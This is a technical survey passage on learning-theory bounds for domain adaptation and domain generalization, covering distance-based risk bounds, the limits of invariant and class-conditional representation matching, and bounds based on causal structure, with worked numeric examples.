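Suppose patients in two hospitals are ill exactly when a blood marker exceeds 0.8. The marker is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the source hospital and between 0.5 and 1.5 in the target, and the predictors are all possible thresholds. A threshold of 0.8 is perfect in both hospitals, so λ = 0. Two thresholds disagree on the patients whose markers fall between them, and the distance term is the largest difference between the hospitals in the share of such patients. Thresholds of 0 and 0.5 give the largest difference, because they disagree on half the source patients and none of the target patients, so the distance term is 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 misclassifies 10% of patients in each hospital, but the bound on its target risk is 10% + 50%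 = 60%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of a coin toss. The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst pair of predictors in the class.

A bound is vacuous if it is true but too large to rule anything out. Vacuous bounds are common with real data. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon product reviews, with clothing as the target. When the source was books or DVDs, the distance alone was well above 1/2, even though their approximation tends to understate it. The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which depends on the richness of the class. With their 1,600 word features and about 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, that term is about 9, although the error being bounded is a probability and can't exceed 1. The distance was still useful for ranking sources, since classifiers trained on more distant products made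 more errors on clothing.

### More than one source, and no target

With several sources S_1, …, S_N, we can apply the bound to each one and take an average with weights α_j that sum to 1:

ε_T(h) ≤ Σ α_j [ε_j(h) + ½d(S_j, T) + λ_j]

Alternatively, we can pool the sources in those proportions and treat the mixture S_α as a single domain:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_α(h) + ½d(S_α, T) + λ_α

Ben-David and colleagues prove two such bounds for the predictor with the lowest weighted training error. One uses the average distance from the sources to the target, and the other uses the distance from the mixture of sources to the target. The mixture is never further from the target than the sources are on average, and it can be much closer. If one hospital treats only young patients and another only old ones, each may be far from a hospital that treats both in equal numbers, while an equal mixture of the two matches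 it. But the mixture bound has a larger ideal joint error, because a single predictor has to work in the target and in all the sources at once. The averaged bound has a separate term λ_j for each source, and a different predictor can attain each term.

Estimating the source risk requires only labelled source data. Estimating the distance also requires unlabelled target data. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish source examples from target examples, since the better it does, the further apart the domains are. Estimating the ideal joint error requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels would not need to adapt a source classifier.

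In domain generalization, then, we can estimate only the first of the three terms. We can measure distances between the sources, but they limit the distance to the target only under a further assumption. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the target lies within a bounded distance of the domains seen in training. Such an assumption bounds the distance but not λ. In the earlier example of a target with every label reversed, the distance is zero, but each predictor's source and target risks sum to 1, so λ = 1.

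### Matched representations and unequal label frequencies

The distance depends on the features, so a learner could reduce it by replacing them with a representation that has nearly the same distribution in every domain, and then fit a classifier with low source risk on top. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe this as minimizing the first two terms of the bound and trace many methods back to it.

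The best-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network, has three parts. An encoder computes the representation, a classifier predicts the label from it, and a discriminator predicts which domain each example came from. Training adjusts the encoder so that the classifier succeeds and the discriminator fails. Other methods directly match means, covariances or other statistics across domains. In domain generalization, the learner matches the sources with one another and relies on the target matching them too.

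An elementary argument shows what can go wrong. If a model's predictions depend only on a matched representation, they have the same distribution in both domains. Say that the model predicts "ill" with frequency q, while the true frequencies of illness are p_S in the source and p_T in the target. Only errors can make the predicted frequency differ from the true one, so the source risk is at least |p_S − q| and the target risk is at least |p_T − q|. Therefore

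ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_S − q| + |q − p_T| ≥ |p_S − p_T|

If half of the source patients are ill and 90% of the target patients are, the source and target error rates sum to at least 40%. A model that makes no errors on source patients therefore misclassifies at least 40% of target patients. Calling every target patient ill would misclassify 10% of them.

This is consistent with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Every predictor that uses the matched representation has a joint error of at least 0.4, so λ, calculated for those predictors, is also at least 0.4. Matching reduced the distance to zero but increased λ, the only term in the bound that can't be measured without target labels.

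Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it for two distributions, take their equal mixture and average the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each distribution from that mixture. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality and is called the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let d_Y be this distance between the two label distributions and d_Z the distance between the two distributions of the representation. If d_Y ≥ d_Z, then

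ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²

The proof applies the triangle inequality from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions and the target labels. In each domain, the distance between labels and predictions is at most the square root of the risk. The distance between the two sets of predictions is at most d_Z, because processing the representations can't increase the distance between their distributions. So d_Y ≤ √ε_S + d_Z + √ε_T. Since √ε_S + √ε_T is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)), moving d_Z to the left and squaring gives the result. The condition d_Y ≥ d_Z keeps the left side nonnegative, so squaring preserves the inequality.

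For label frequencies of 0.5 and 0.9 and perfectly matched representations, the Jensen-Shannon bound is only about 0.073, compared with 0.4 from the elementary argument. The elementary bound is always at least as strong when the match is perfect. The Jensen-Shannon bound also covers approximate matching, but it falls to zero once the representation distributions are as far apart as the label distributions. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extend it to any number of classes in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, and conclude that algorithms that match representations and minimize source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

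Equal label frequencies don't make matching safe either. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the source, where the label is 1 if x > −1/2. In the target, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x < 3/2. The rule "predict 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect in both domains. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value matches the domains perfectly, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1, but every point then has opposite labels in the two domains. Any predictor's source and target risks now sum to 1, so λ has risen from 0 to 1. Nothing in the training objective penalizes this mismatch in labels.

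### The same limit with many domains

The elementary argument also applies to several sources. Suppose the illness rate is 10% in one source, 30% in another and 50% in the target, and the predictions have the same distribution in all three. The three risks then sum to at least 0.4, however often the model predicts illness. The two source risks alone sum to at least 0.2, so some of the error must appear in the training data, whereas with a single source it could all occur in the target.

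Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, extend the Jensen-Shannon argument to N sources and an unseen target by adding up the inequality over all pairs of domains:

Σ d_Y(i, j) ≤ Σ d_Z(i, j) + N Σ √ε_k

The first two sums run over pairs and the last over the N + 1 domains. Ilse and colleagues print a factor of 2 instead of N, but each domain belongs to N pairs, so their argument supports N. If the representation matches everywhere, the first sum on the right vanishes, and the risk term alone must be at least as large as the total difference in label frequency.

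Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, study the conflict in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let A be the domain an example came from and Z its representation. An ideal representation would keep all the information about the label Y and none about A. This may be impossible when Y and A are dependent, as they are whenever label frequencies differ. The chain rule for mutual information gives a simple limit for any number of domains:

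H(Y | Z) ≥ I(Y; A) − I(A; Z)

H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known, and it equals the lowest cross-entropy loss any classifier can reach with that representation. I(Y; A) is the amount of information the domain provides about the label, which the learner can't change. If the representation contains no information about the domain, the loss is at least I(Y; A). For two equally common domains with positive-label frequencies of 0.5 and 0.9, this lower bound is about 0.15 bits, compared with a total label uncertainty of 0.88 bits. Each bit of information about the domain that the representation contains lowers the bound by one bit.

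### Matching within each class

The usual reply is to match the representation separately for each label, so that its distribution among ill patients is the same at every hospital, and likewise among healthy patients. Formally, P(φ(X) | Y) must be the same in every domain, a condition that Tachet des Combes and colleagues call generalized label shift. A perfect classifier's output satisfies this condition even if label frequencies differ, so the basic objection no longer applies.

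Under this condition, a classifier that uses the representation has the same error rate within each class in both domains. Its overall risk is an average of these rates, weighted by how common the classes are, so the target risk can't exceed the highest class error rate in the source. Suppose a detector misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. Its risk is 6% if half the patients are ill, 9.2% if 90% are, and never more than 10%. The guarantee includes neither a distance between feature distributions nor an ideal joint error.

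If the condition holds only approximately, Tachet des Combes and colleagues bound the difference between source and target risk for k classes by

‖p_S − p_T‖₁ · (highest class error in the source) + 2(k − 1)Δ

Here ‖p_S − p_T‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences in class frequency, and Δ is the largest change between domains in how often the classifier mistakes one given class for another. Without target labels, Δ is unknown.

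In domain adaptation, the missing target labels also prevent direct matching within classes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight the source classes to the target's frequencies and match the overall distributions. They prove that this also matches the distributions within classes if the representation separates the classes into regions that are the same in both domains. They calculate the weights using the classifier's error rates. In the influenza example, 80% of influenza patients and 10% of others have a fever. If 38% of patients at a new clinic have a fever, then 40% have influenza, because 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.38. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) estimates the target's label frequencies by a different method. Both approaches need unlabelled target data.

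In domain generalization, the sources all have labels, so a learner can match them class by class. Whether the target matches too is again an assumption, and Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, show how it can fail. In their example, the label is 1 exactly when a hidden stable feature c is at least 0. The learner observes x1 = c + a and x2 = a, where a is 1 in the first source, 2 in the second and 0 in the target. The distribution of c within each class also differs between the sources, in a way that exactly cancels the change in a:

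| Domain | a | c when the label is 1 | x1 when the label is 1 | x1 when the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Source 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Target | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All the distributions are uniform. Within each class, x1 has the same distribution in both sources, and a threshold at 1.5 classifies every source example correctly. In the target, the same threshold correctly classifies only a quarter of the examples with label 1, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. The difference x1 − x2 equals c and predicts the label perfectly in every domain, but its distribution within each class varies between the sources, so class-conditional matching rejects it.

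Mahajan and colleagues show that the method works if the stable feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain. The learned representation is then independent of the domain once the stable feature is known. This is a strong requirement, and handwritten digits, for example, violate it if people in one country write their sevens differently from people in another.

Even when the requirement roughly holds, the learner may learn the wrong feature. In a synthetic test with a simple spurious feature and a complicated stable one, the stable feature had similar distributions in both sources. Ordinary training reached 58% accuracy in the target, and three methods that match within classes reached 56%, 59% and 65%. The spurious feature can also be made to match within classes, and Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the network learns it first because it is simple. Matching pairs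 of examples with the same value of the stable feature raised accuracy to 78%, but that requires knowing the stable feature.

### A bound for randomly drawn domains

Dong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, avoid a direct distance to one particular target by treating domains as random draws from a population, such as hospitals picked from a national register. They bound the probability that a model's average risk in the target domains differs from its average risk in the sources by at least t. For a loss between 0 and 1, and with the free constant in their bound set to 1/2, the probability is at most

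(1/t) · [√2 · (average of √I(W; D_i)) + 2√2 · √I(R; D) + 8L*]

I(W; D_i) measures how much information the trained model W contains about the i-th source domain. It is small if the model has learned nothing specific to that source. I(R; D) measures how much information the representation R contains about the domain, and is zero for a matched representation. L* is the lowest average risk across the population of domains that any classifier could reach with this representation, and it corresponds to the ideal joint error.

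The bound assumes that the targets come from the same population as the sources and are independent of them, though the sources may be correlated with one another. This is plausible when the domains are hospitals on a register, but less so when they are years and the target is next year. The loss must also be bounded and satisfy the triangle inequality, which the error rate satisfies but squared error does not. The main result assumes unlimited data from each source, and Dong and colleagues treat finite samples separately.

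Since L* remains in the bound, so does the problem of unequal label frequencies. If a population consists of two equally common kinds of hospital, with illness at 50% and 90%, a perfectly matched representation has an L* of at least 0.2. Even without this problem, the bound guarantees little. If both information terms are zero and the best classifier errs on just 1% of cases, the bound only limits the probability of a gap of 10 percentage points or more to 0.8. The bound also grows in proportion to 1/t. Dong and colleagues derive versions in which the gap grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, but these don't shrink to zero even if all the domains are identical.

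The learner can't compute I(R; D) because it also depends on unseen domains. Dong and colleagues prove that the sources can substitute for the population if the model reveals little about each source. How well they substitute also depends on the largest ratio between two probability densities, one of which involves the unseen domains. Their algorithm therefore matches both the representations and the gradients across the sources. The gradients are the directions in which each source's data would change the model's parameters. They argue that neither kind of matching is enough alone.

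A match between distributions is also hard to verify. Dong and colleagues prove that if a representation has more than 2b + 1 dimensions, infinitely many different distributions fit any two batches of b examples equally well. Their networks have 2,048 dimensions and an effective batch of about 640 examples, which exceeds this threshold. Dong and colleagues instead match each dimension separately, which leaves the dependence between dimensions unchecked.

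Dong and colleagues' algorithm averaged 71.2% accuracy on seven image datasets, against 68.7% for ordinary training. Most of the gain came from a dataset of digits with misleading colours. Without it, the averages are 71.1% and 70.5%. They used target data to choose the settings of every method in this comparison, which would be impossible with an unseen target.

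## What does a bound gain from shared causal structure?

The distance bounds are weak mainly because they include the ideal joint error, which we can't bound from source data. A causal assumption helps if we use a different bound, in which the corresponding term measures how much the label's conditional distribution changes between domains. That term is zero if the representation is invariant.

### Two ways for the risk to change

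Let Z = φ(X) be a representation and h a predictor that uses only Z, with a loss between 0 and M. Write p_S(z) and p_T(z) for the densities of Z in the source and the target. Among the cases with Z = z, h has some expected loss, which we can call its conditional risk and write as r_S(z) or r_T(z). Adding and subtracting the same integral gives

ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) = ∫ [p_T(z) − p_S(z)] r_S(z) dz + ∫ p_T(z) [r_T(z) − r_S(z)] dz

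The first integral is the effect of meeting some values of Z more often than before. The second is the effect of a change in the label given Z. If a quantity lies between 0 and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most M times their total variation distance (TV). Applying this to both integrals gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + M · TV(P_S(Z), P_T(Z)) + M · E_T[TV(P_S(Y | Z), P_T(Y | Z))]

where E_T averages over the target's values of Z. An invariant representation removes the last term, while a matched representation removes the middle one.

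As with the distance bounds, we can estimate only the first term from source data, and estimating the last term requires target labels. Assuming invariance removes this last term, which is the hardest to estimate, but we would need target labels to check the assumption.

### A vacuous bound on a constant risk

In the four-feature example, the parents X1 and X2 both shift by t, and the label is their sum plus noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian. If two Gaussian distributions have independent components of variance one and means that are δ apart, their total variation distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For t = 3, the means of (X1, X2) are 3√2 ≈ 4.24 apart, so the total variation distance is about 0.97.

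Squared error has no upper limit, so we have to cap it before applying the bound. With a cap of M = 9, the predictor X1 + X2 has a source risk of just under 1. The bound on its target risk is about 1 + 9 × 0.97 = 9.7, which is more than the largest possible loss. With a cap of 100, the bound is 97.6. The predictor's actual risk is the same in both domains, with or without a cap.

The table gives both distances for each representation at t = 3, along with the squared-error risk without a cap:

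| Representation | Distance between features | Distance between label conditionals | Source risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 (the parents) | 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| X4 alone | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| X1 − X2 | 0 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 39.00 |

The two distances add up to 0.97 for the parents and 0.92 for X1 − X2, so the bound allows a larger increase in risk for the parents. But the risk for the parents doesn't change, while the risk for X1 − X2 rises from 3 to 39.

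The exact formula explains the discrepancy: the error of X1 + X2 is U_Y whatever the values of X1 and X2, so the conditional risk is constant and the first integral is zero. More generally, we can replace M in the middle term with the difference between the highest and lowest conditional risk. In this example, that difference is zero however much the feature distribution shifts.

For the conditional risk to be constant, the noise must have the same variance everywhere, in addition to invariance, and the predictor must be right everywhere, including where the source has little data. Here the true relation is linear, so a line fitted to the source data is also right far away from them.

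Another predictor equals X1 + X2 up to a value of 4 and stays at 4 beyond that, much as a decision tree gives a constant prediction beyond its training data. Only 0.2% of source cases have X1 + X2 above 4, so its source risk is 1.001. In the target, 92% of cases do, and its risk is 6.9. This predictor uses the same invariant set as the linear one and has almost as low a source risk, so a bound derived without assumptions about the predictor's form has to hold for both.

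### When the label causes the features

So far, we have split the joint distribution into P(Z) and P(Y | Z). If the label causes the features, it is often better to split it into P(Y) and P(Z | Y). Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove a bound of this kind for a loss that changes by at most L per unit of distance in the feature space:

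ε_T ≤ ε_S + Σ |p_T(c) − p_S(c)| · ε_S(c) + L · Σ p_T(c) · W(c)

The sums run over the classes c, where p(c) is the frequency of class c and ε_S(c) is the source risk within it. W(c) is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target features of that class, which is the average distance we would have to move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. A change in label frequencies now adds little to the bound if the classifier makes few errors in each class.

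For the earlier detector with class error rates of 10% and 2%, a rise in the illness rate from 50% to 90% raised the risk from 6% to 9.2%. Yeom and colleagues' bound is 6% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 10.8%. If we take the detector's output as Z, the first decomposition gives 6% + 35.2% + 8.8% = 50%.

To obtain a training objective, Yeom and colleagues then replace the Wasserstein term with the sum of an alignment loss, the spread of each class and the diameter of the feature space. A Wasserstein distance cannot exceed the diameter of the space, and the other two quantities are never negative, so the sum is an upper bound on the Wasserstein term however badly the features match. The final bound is therefore never tighter than one that assumes the largest possible feature shift.

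Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, get more out of the same split. A conditionally invariant component is a feature whose distribution within each class is the same in every source and in the target. They assume that such components exist and help to predict the label, and they reweight the source classes to match the target's label frequencies. For any classifier built on a representation,

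ε_T ≤ (average reweighted source risk) + (average error in the class weights) + Ψ

Ψ measures how far the representation is from being conditionally invariant. It is the largest difference between the target and any source in how often a classifier assigns a given label to members of a given class. The class weights can be estimated from unlabelled target data, but estimating Ψ directly would require target labels.

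In a linear model, source data can say something about Ψ. Suppose each domain shifts the average features of a class, and the noise around that average is Gaussian with the same covariance everywhere. Wu and colleagues prove that for a linear representation

Ψ ≤ √(2ζΠ)

for the class where ζΠ is largest. Π is the average squared difference between the class means of the sources, relative to the noise, so we can estimate it. ζ limits how much further the target may shift than the sources do, and we have to assume a value for it. With a single direction of shift, ζ = 4 means that the target lies within twice the typical source shift of every source. No finite ζ works if the target shifts in a direction in which the sources never differ.

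If the class means of a one-dimensional representation differ between sources by a tenth of a standard deviation and ζ = 4, the bound on Ψ is 0.28. The target's class means can then differ by at most 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to a total variation distance of only 0.08. So even small differences between the sources lead to a weak guarantee, partly because the inequality is loose.

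Restricting a classifier to invariant components also increases its error, but only slightly when there are many of them. Wu and colleagues consider p features with independent noise, of which d shift between domains. In each feature, the two class means are ξ standard deviations above and below zero. The excess risk of the best conditionally invariant classifier shrinks exponentially with ξ²(p − d), where p − d is the number of invariant features. For ξ = 0.5, this classifier misclassifies 16% of cases with four invariant features, 2.3% with 16 and 0.003% with 64.

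An invariant classifier can also help check other classifiers. Suppose label frequencies don't change and h_inv is conditionally invariant, so that its risk is the same in both domains. By the triangle inequality, the risk of any other classifier h differs from its rate of disagreement with h_inv by at most the risk of h_inv. Wu and colleagues apply this in both domains to show that the increase in the risk of h differs from the increase in disagreement by at most twice the risk of h_inv.

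For example, suppose h errs on 2% of source cases and h_inv on 5%, and they disagree on 6% of source cases but 50% of target cases. The target risk of h is then 2% plus the 44-point rise in disagreement, give or take 10 points, so it lies between 36% and 56%. We could therefore detect a serious failure without target labels. In practice, h_inv is learned from the sources, and any departure from invariance widens the interval.

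### Expansion functions

The factor ζ describes how much a small variation among the sources can grow in the target. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a general version of this idea that doesn't need a linear model. They define two properties of a one-dimensional feature:

- Its variation is the largest distance, over all classes and pairs of domains, between its distributions within a class.
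- Its informativeness measures how well it separates the classes. For each pair of classes, take the distance between the feature's distributions in the domain where they are closest, then average over the pairs.

An expansion function s is an increasing function with s(x) ≥ x that tends to zero as x does. Ye and colleagues call a problem learnable if some expansion function s and some threshold δ satisfy

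variation over all domains ≤ s(variation over the sources)

for every feature whose informativeness in the sources is at least δ. If s(x) = 3x, for example, an informative feature varies at most three times as much over all domains as it does over the sources.

The bound limits the gap between a classifier's highest risk over all domains and its highest risk over the sources. If the loss has an upper limit and the classifier is linear in its representation, the gap is at most a constant times s(V), where V is the representation's variation over the sources. Calculating V requires checking every linear combination of the features, because a shift may not appear in any single feature. For example, if two features always agree in one domain and always disagree in another, each can have the same distribution in both domains, but their sum can't.

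For classifiers that aren't linear in the representation, the bound requires further conditions on the densities and is much weaker. It is proportional to

s(V)^(α²/(α + d)²)

where d is the number of features and α describes how regular their densities are. If α = d, the exponent is 1/4, and s(V) must fall by a factor of 16 to halve the bound.

Unlike the total variation decomposition, this bound has no separate term for a shift in the features, because it also assumes that every class is equally common in every domain. Under that assumption, if a representation has the same distribution within each class in every domain, its joint distribution with the label is also the same in every domain. Both distances in the decomposition are then zero, and so is the gap. Without balanced classes, Ye and colleagues need another term for the imbalance.

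There is also a lower bound. For a wide range of expansion functions, some learnable problem exists in which the best source classifier has a gap of at least a constant times s(V), so no general argument can do without s. The lower bound uses a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure variation, while the upper bounds use total variation. For small shifts, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the total variation distance, so the two results don't determine the rate as precisely as they appear to.

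We can estimate variation and informativeness from source data, but not the expansion function s. Suppose every 0 in the source images has a red background and every 1 has a blue one, and the target reverses the colours. Colour then has zero variation across the source domains but large variation once the target is included. Every expansion function has s(0) = 0, so none can cover this problem, yet the source data would be the same if colour were reliable in the target.

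Ye and colleagues examined s in practice by training thousands of networks on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, and measuring about two million features. Some uninformative features barely varied across the source domains but varied a lot overall, so no reasonably flat expansion function fitted the full set. One did fit when they kept only features with an informativeness of at least 0.15, and higher thresholds gave flatter curves. The finding is about flatness because any finite collection of features with nonzero variation has some expansion function. Measuring s also required data from the held-out domain.

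Variation can help choose between trained models even without s. Ye and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on held-out source data minus a multiple of its average variation. They set the multiple with a rule of thumb because s is unknown. Selecting models by this score instead of accuracy alone raised average target accuracy by 1.7, 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points on three image datasets.

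### Source coverage when the label's rule varies

All these bounds improve as the relation between features and label becomes more stable. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the relation changes gradually from domain to domain. They divide the representation into causal content, which determines the label, and style, which doesn't. Domains with similar style distributions have similar rules for predicting the label from the content. For instance, camera traps in two cloudy forests may need similar rules for recognizing animals, while one in a desert needs a different rule.

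Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each source. For a new domain, it compares the style of unlabelled target examples with that of each source, picks the K nearest sources and averages their classifiers, giving closer ones more weight. The networks stay fixed, and Jiang and colleagues call this domain generalization. In the terminology used here, it is domain adaptation, because the predictions depend on a set of target examples.

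The theory assumes that each rule is a softmax classifier, which turns linear scores into class probabilities, and that its coefficients change smoothly with the style distribution. The sources and the target are independent draws from one population of domains. With E sources, the expected error in the target coefficients is then at most a constant times

(classifier error) + (style error) + (K/E)^(1/D) + (representation error)

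Each term has a different origin:

- The classifier error comes from fitting each source's rule to a finite sample, and shrinks with the square root of the smallest source sample.
- The style error comes from estimating the style distributions. If style has ten dimensions, the target's part of it shrinks only as n^(−1/10), where n is the number of target examples.
- (K/E)^(1/D) is the source-coverage term, which reflects how far away the nearest sources are. D is the number of dimensions along which the style distributions themselves vary.
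- The representation error is the typical distance between the learned features and the true content and style.

With K = 2 and E = 32, the coverage term is 0.06 if D = 1 and 0.5 if D = 4. For a fixed K, halving this term requires 2^D times as many sources. The excess risk is at most proportional to the square of these errors, so it is small when all of them are small.

The sample sizes, K and E are known, and source data give some idea of D and of how fast the rules change with style. Measuring the representation error, however, would require the true content and style, and this error doesn't automatically shrink as the samples grow. The bound therefore shows what happens if the representation is good, but not whether a particular representation is good.

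Jiang and colleagues' experiments support the reweighting more on camera-trap images than on satellite images. On satellite images, LADDER reached 50.2% accuracy and ordinary training 46.7%, but equal weights for all sources already gave 49.7%. On camera-trap images, LADDER reached 61.7%, compared with 44.4% for equal weights and 42.3% for ordinary training. However, on a score that counts every species equally, LADDER barely beat ordinary training, 11.6 to 11.2.

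### Features that are stable only in the sources

A feature can also be stable in every source and still change in the target. *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives such features their own term in a bound. It starts from an earlier bound that adds four quantities: a weighted average of the source risks, the largest distance between two sources, the distance from the target to the nearest mixture of sources, and the difference between the domains' labelling rules. The last two correspond to the two distances in the total variation decomposition.

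They then sort the coordinates of a representation into three groups:

- Domain-invariant features have the same distribution in all sources and all possible targets.
- Spurious invariant features have the same distribution in all sources but a different one in some target.
- Domain-variant features have different distributions in at least two sources.

In the paper's example, all cats in the source domains are black and all dogs are white, while the target domain has white cats and black dogs. Colour is then a spurious invariant feature, where "invariant" means that the distribution of the feature itself is the same across domains, as it is for a matched representation.

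The bound assumes that the domain-invariant features determine the label exactly and that the loss is at most L times the prediction error. For a target T,

ε_T ≤ Σ π_s ε_s + L · [A/3 + G/3 + B·R/3 + F]

The weights π_s add up to 1. A is the distance from the target to a set of distributions around the sources, and G is the largest distance between two sources. Both distances depend only on the domain-variant features, and a shift adds to them only to the extent that the predictor responds to it. R measures how strongly the predictor depends on the spurious invariant features, and B is the largest change in their density between the sources and the target. F is the difference between the labelling rules and is zero if the rules are the same everywhere.

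Perfectly matching the sources removes A and G but leaves B·R. Data augmentation, such as mixing the visual styles of two sources, can reduce R by revealing that a spurious feature is unstable. If the augmentation changes only features that already vary, R stays the same and G may increase. Wang and colleagues conclude that matching and data augmentation complement each other. In their experiments, adding three artificial domains to three real sources raised average accuracy from 62% to 78% on digits, from 75% to 79% on pictures in four artistic styles, and from 61.9% to 62.8% on Office-Home.

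Source data are enough to estimate the source risks and G. They don't determine R, the unknown part of the decomposition, because spurious invariant features and domain-invariant features differ only in the target domain.

The assumptions are also stricter than they look. If features with a fixed distribution determine the label by a fixed rule, label frequencies can't change, so any label shift has to appear in F. The four-feature example doesn't satisfy the assumptions because the parents' distribution shifts. The definitions apply to one coordinate at a time, but the bound assumes that the joint distribution of each group is stable. Stability of each coordinate doesn't guarantee this, because two features can each keep the same distribution across domains while agreeing in one domain and disagreeing in another.

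### Necessary and sufficient conditions

One can also ask when a predictor is optimal in every domain, without measuring how far it falls short. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, study this question with unlimited data from each of a few sources. In their model, causal factors determine the label's distribution in the same way everywhere. The input, such as an image, arises from these factors together with environmental factors that merely correlate with the label. They make two assumptions:

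- Label identifiability: two sets of causal factors can produce the same input only if they give the label the same distribution.
- Causal support: every possible value of the causal factors occurs in at least one source.

Under the second assumption, the bound doesn't need a term for the distance between feature distributions. A predictor that is optimal at each value of the causal factors is optimal for any distribution over those values. Its excess risk is therefore zero in every domain, although its risk can still rise if the target domain contains more cases that are hard to predict.

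Vuong and colleagues identify two necessary conditions. The predictor must be optimal in every source, and its representation g(X) must keep all the information that the input contains about the invariant features g_c(X):

I(g(X); g_c(X)) = I(X; g_c(X))

where I is mutual information. The representation may contain other information too. They prove that a classifier on top of g can be optimal in every domain exactly when g satisfies this equation.

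Optimality in the sources isn't sufficient. If the sources show cows on grass and camels on sand, a classifier that looks only at the background can be optimal in all of them. Vuong and colleagues prove that it becomes sufficient if any one of the following also holds:

- The representation is itself invariant, so it depends only on the causal factors.
- The sources together contain every combination of causal and environmental factors, including cows on sand.
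- The predictor remains optimal after every transformation of the data that leaves the invariant features intact.

With enough source data, we can check whether a predictor is close to optimal in each source. The other conditions refer to causal factors that we don't observe or to combinations that may be missing from the sources. For this reason, Vuong and colleagues regard most algorithms as attempts to make a sufficient condition more likely to hold. This can backfire if an algorithm removes information that the second necessary condition requires.

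The information bottleneck penalizes a representation for the information it keeps about the input. If shape and background both predict the label perfectly in the source domains, the representation with the lowest penalty may keep only the background. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, raising the penalty's strength from 1 to 100 lowered average target accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1% when sketches were the target, but hardly changed when photographs were.

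These conditions apply only if a single predictor can be optimal in every domain. The four-feature example has no such predictor, because X3 is an effect of the label that shifts between domains, and so does the best way to use it. Vuong and colleagues' model avoids this case by leaving out effects of the label. In that model, once the causal factors are known, nothing else in the input helps to predict the label, so a predictor can be invariant without losing accuracy. When effects of the label are available, there is a trade-off between invariance and accuracy.

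### The cost of demanding more invariance

Adding a source domain can only shrink the set of invariant representations, since a representation that is invariant across five domains is also invariant across any four of them. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, turn this observation into a result about information. They consider representations Z that maximize

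I(Z; Y) − λ Σ I(Z; D | Y, D ∈ {i, j})

where D is the domain and the sum runs over all pairs of sources i and j. Each term in the sum is zero exactly when Z has the same distribution within each class in both domains. A new source adds terms that can't be negative, so the best achievable value can't rise. If the best representations satisfy the invariance requirement exactly, the information they carry about the label can't rise either.

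This argument needs I(Z; Y) to be calculated on the same population throughout. If we recalculate it after adding a source domain, it can go up, for example because the new domain has clearer images.

The four-feature example shows the same effect for invariance of the label given the features. If only X1 and X2 shift between the sources, all four features form an invariant set with a risk of 1/3. If we add a source in which the mechanism for X3 differs, we have to drop X3, and the risk rises to 1/2. If we add another in which the mechanism for X4 differs, only the parents remain, and the risk rises to 1. With Gaussian noise, the information that the invariant set carries about the label in the original source falls from 1.58 bits to 1.29 and then to 0.79.

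As shown earlier, dropping X3 and X4 helps only if their mechanisms shift far enough in the target. Without the additional sources, we wouldn't know that these mechanisms can shift.

Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring invariance only within subsets of domains. Their network, MESSI, has several components called experts, and a routing function sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction. Training aligns an expert's features only across the domains and classes that it mainly serves. In theory, this can preserve predictive features that are stable in some domains but not in others. However, good predictions on an unseen target also require routing to suitable experts, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

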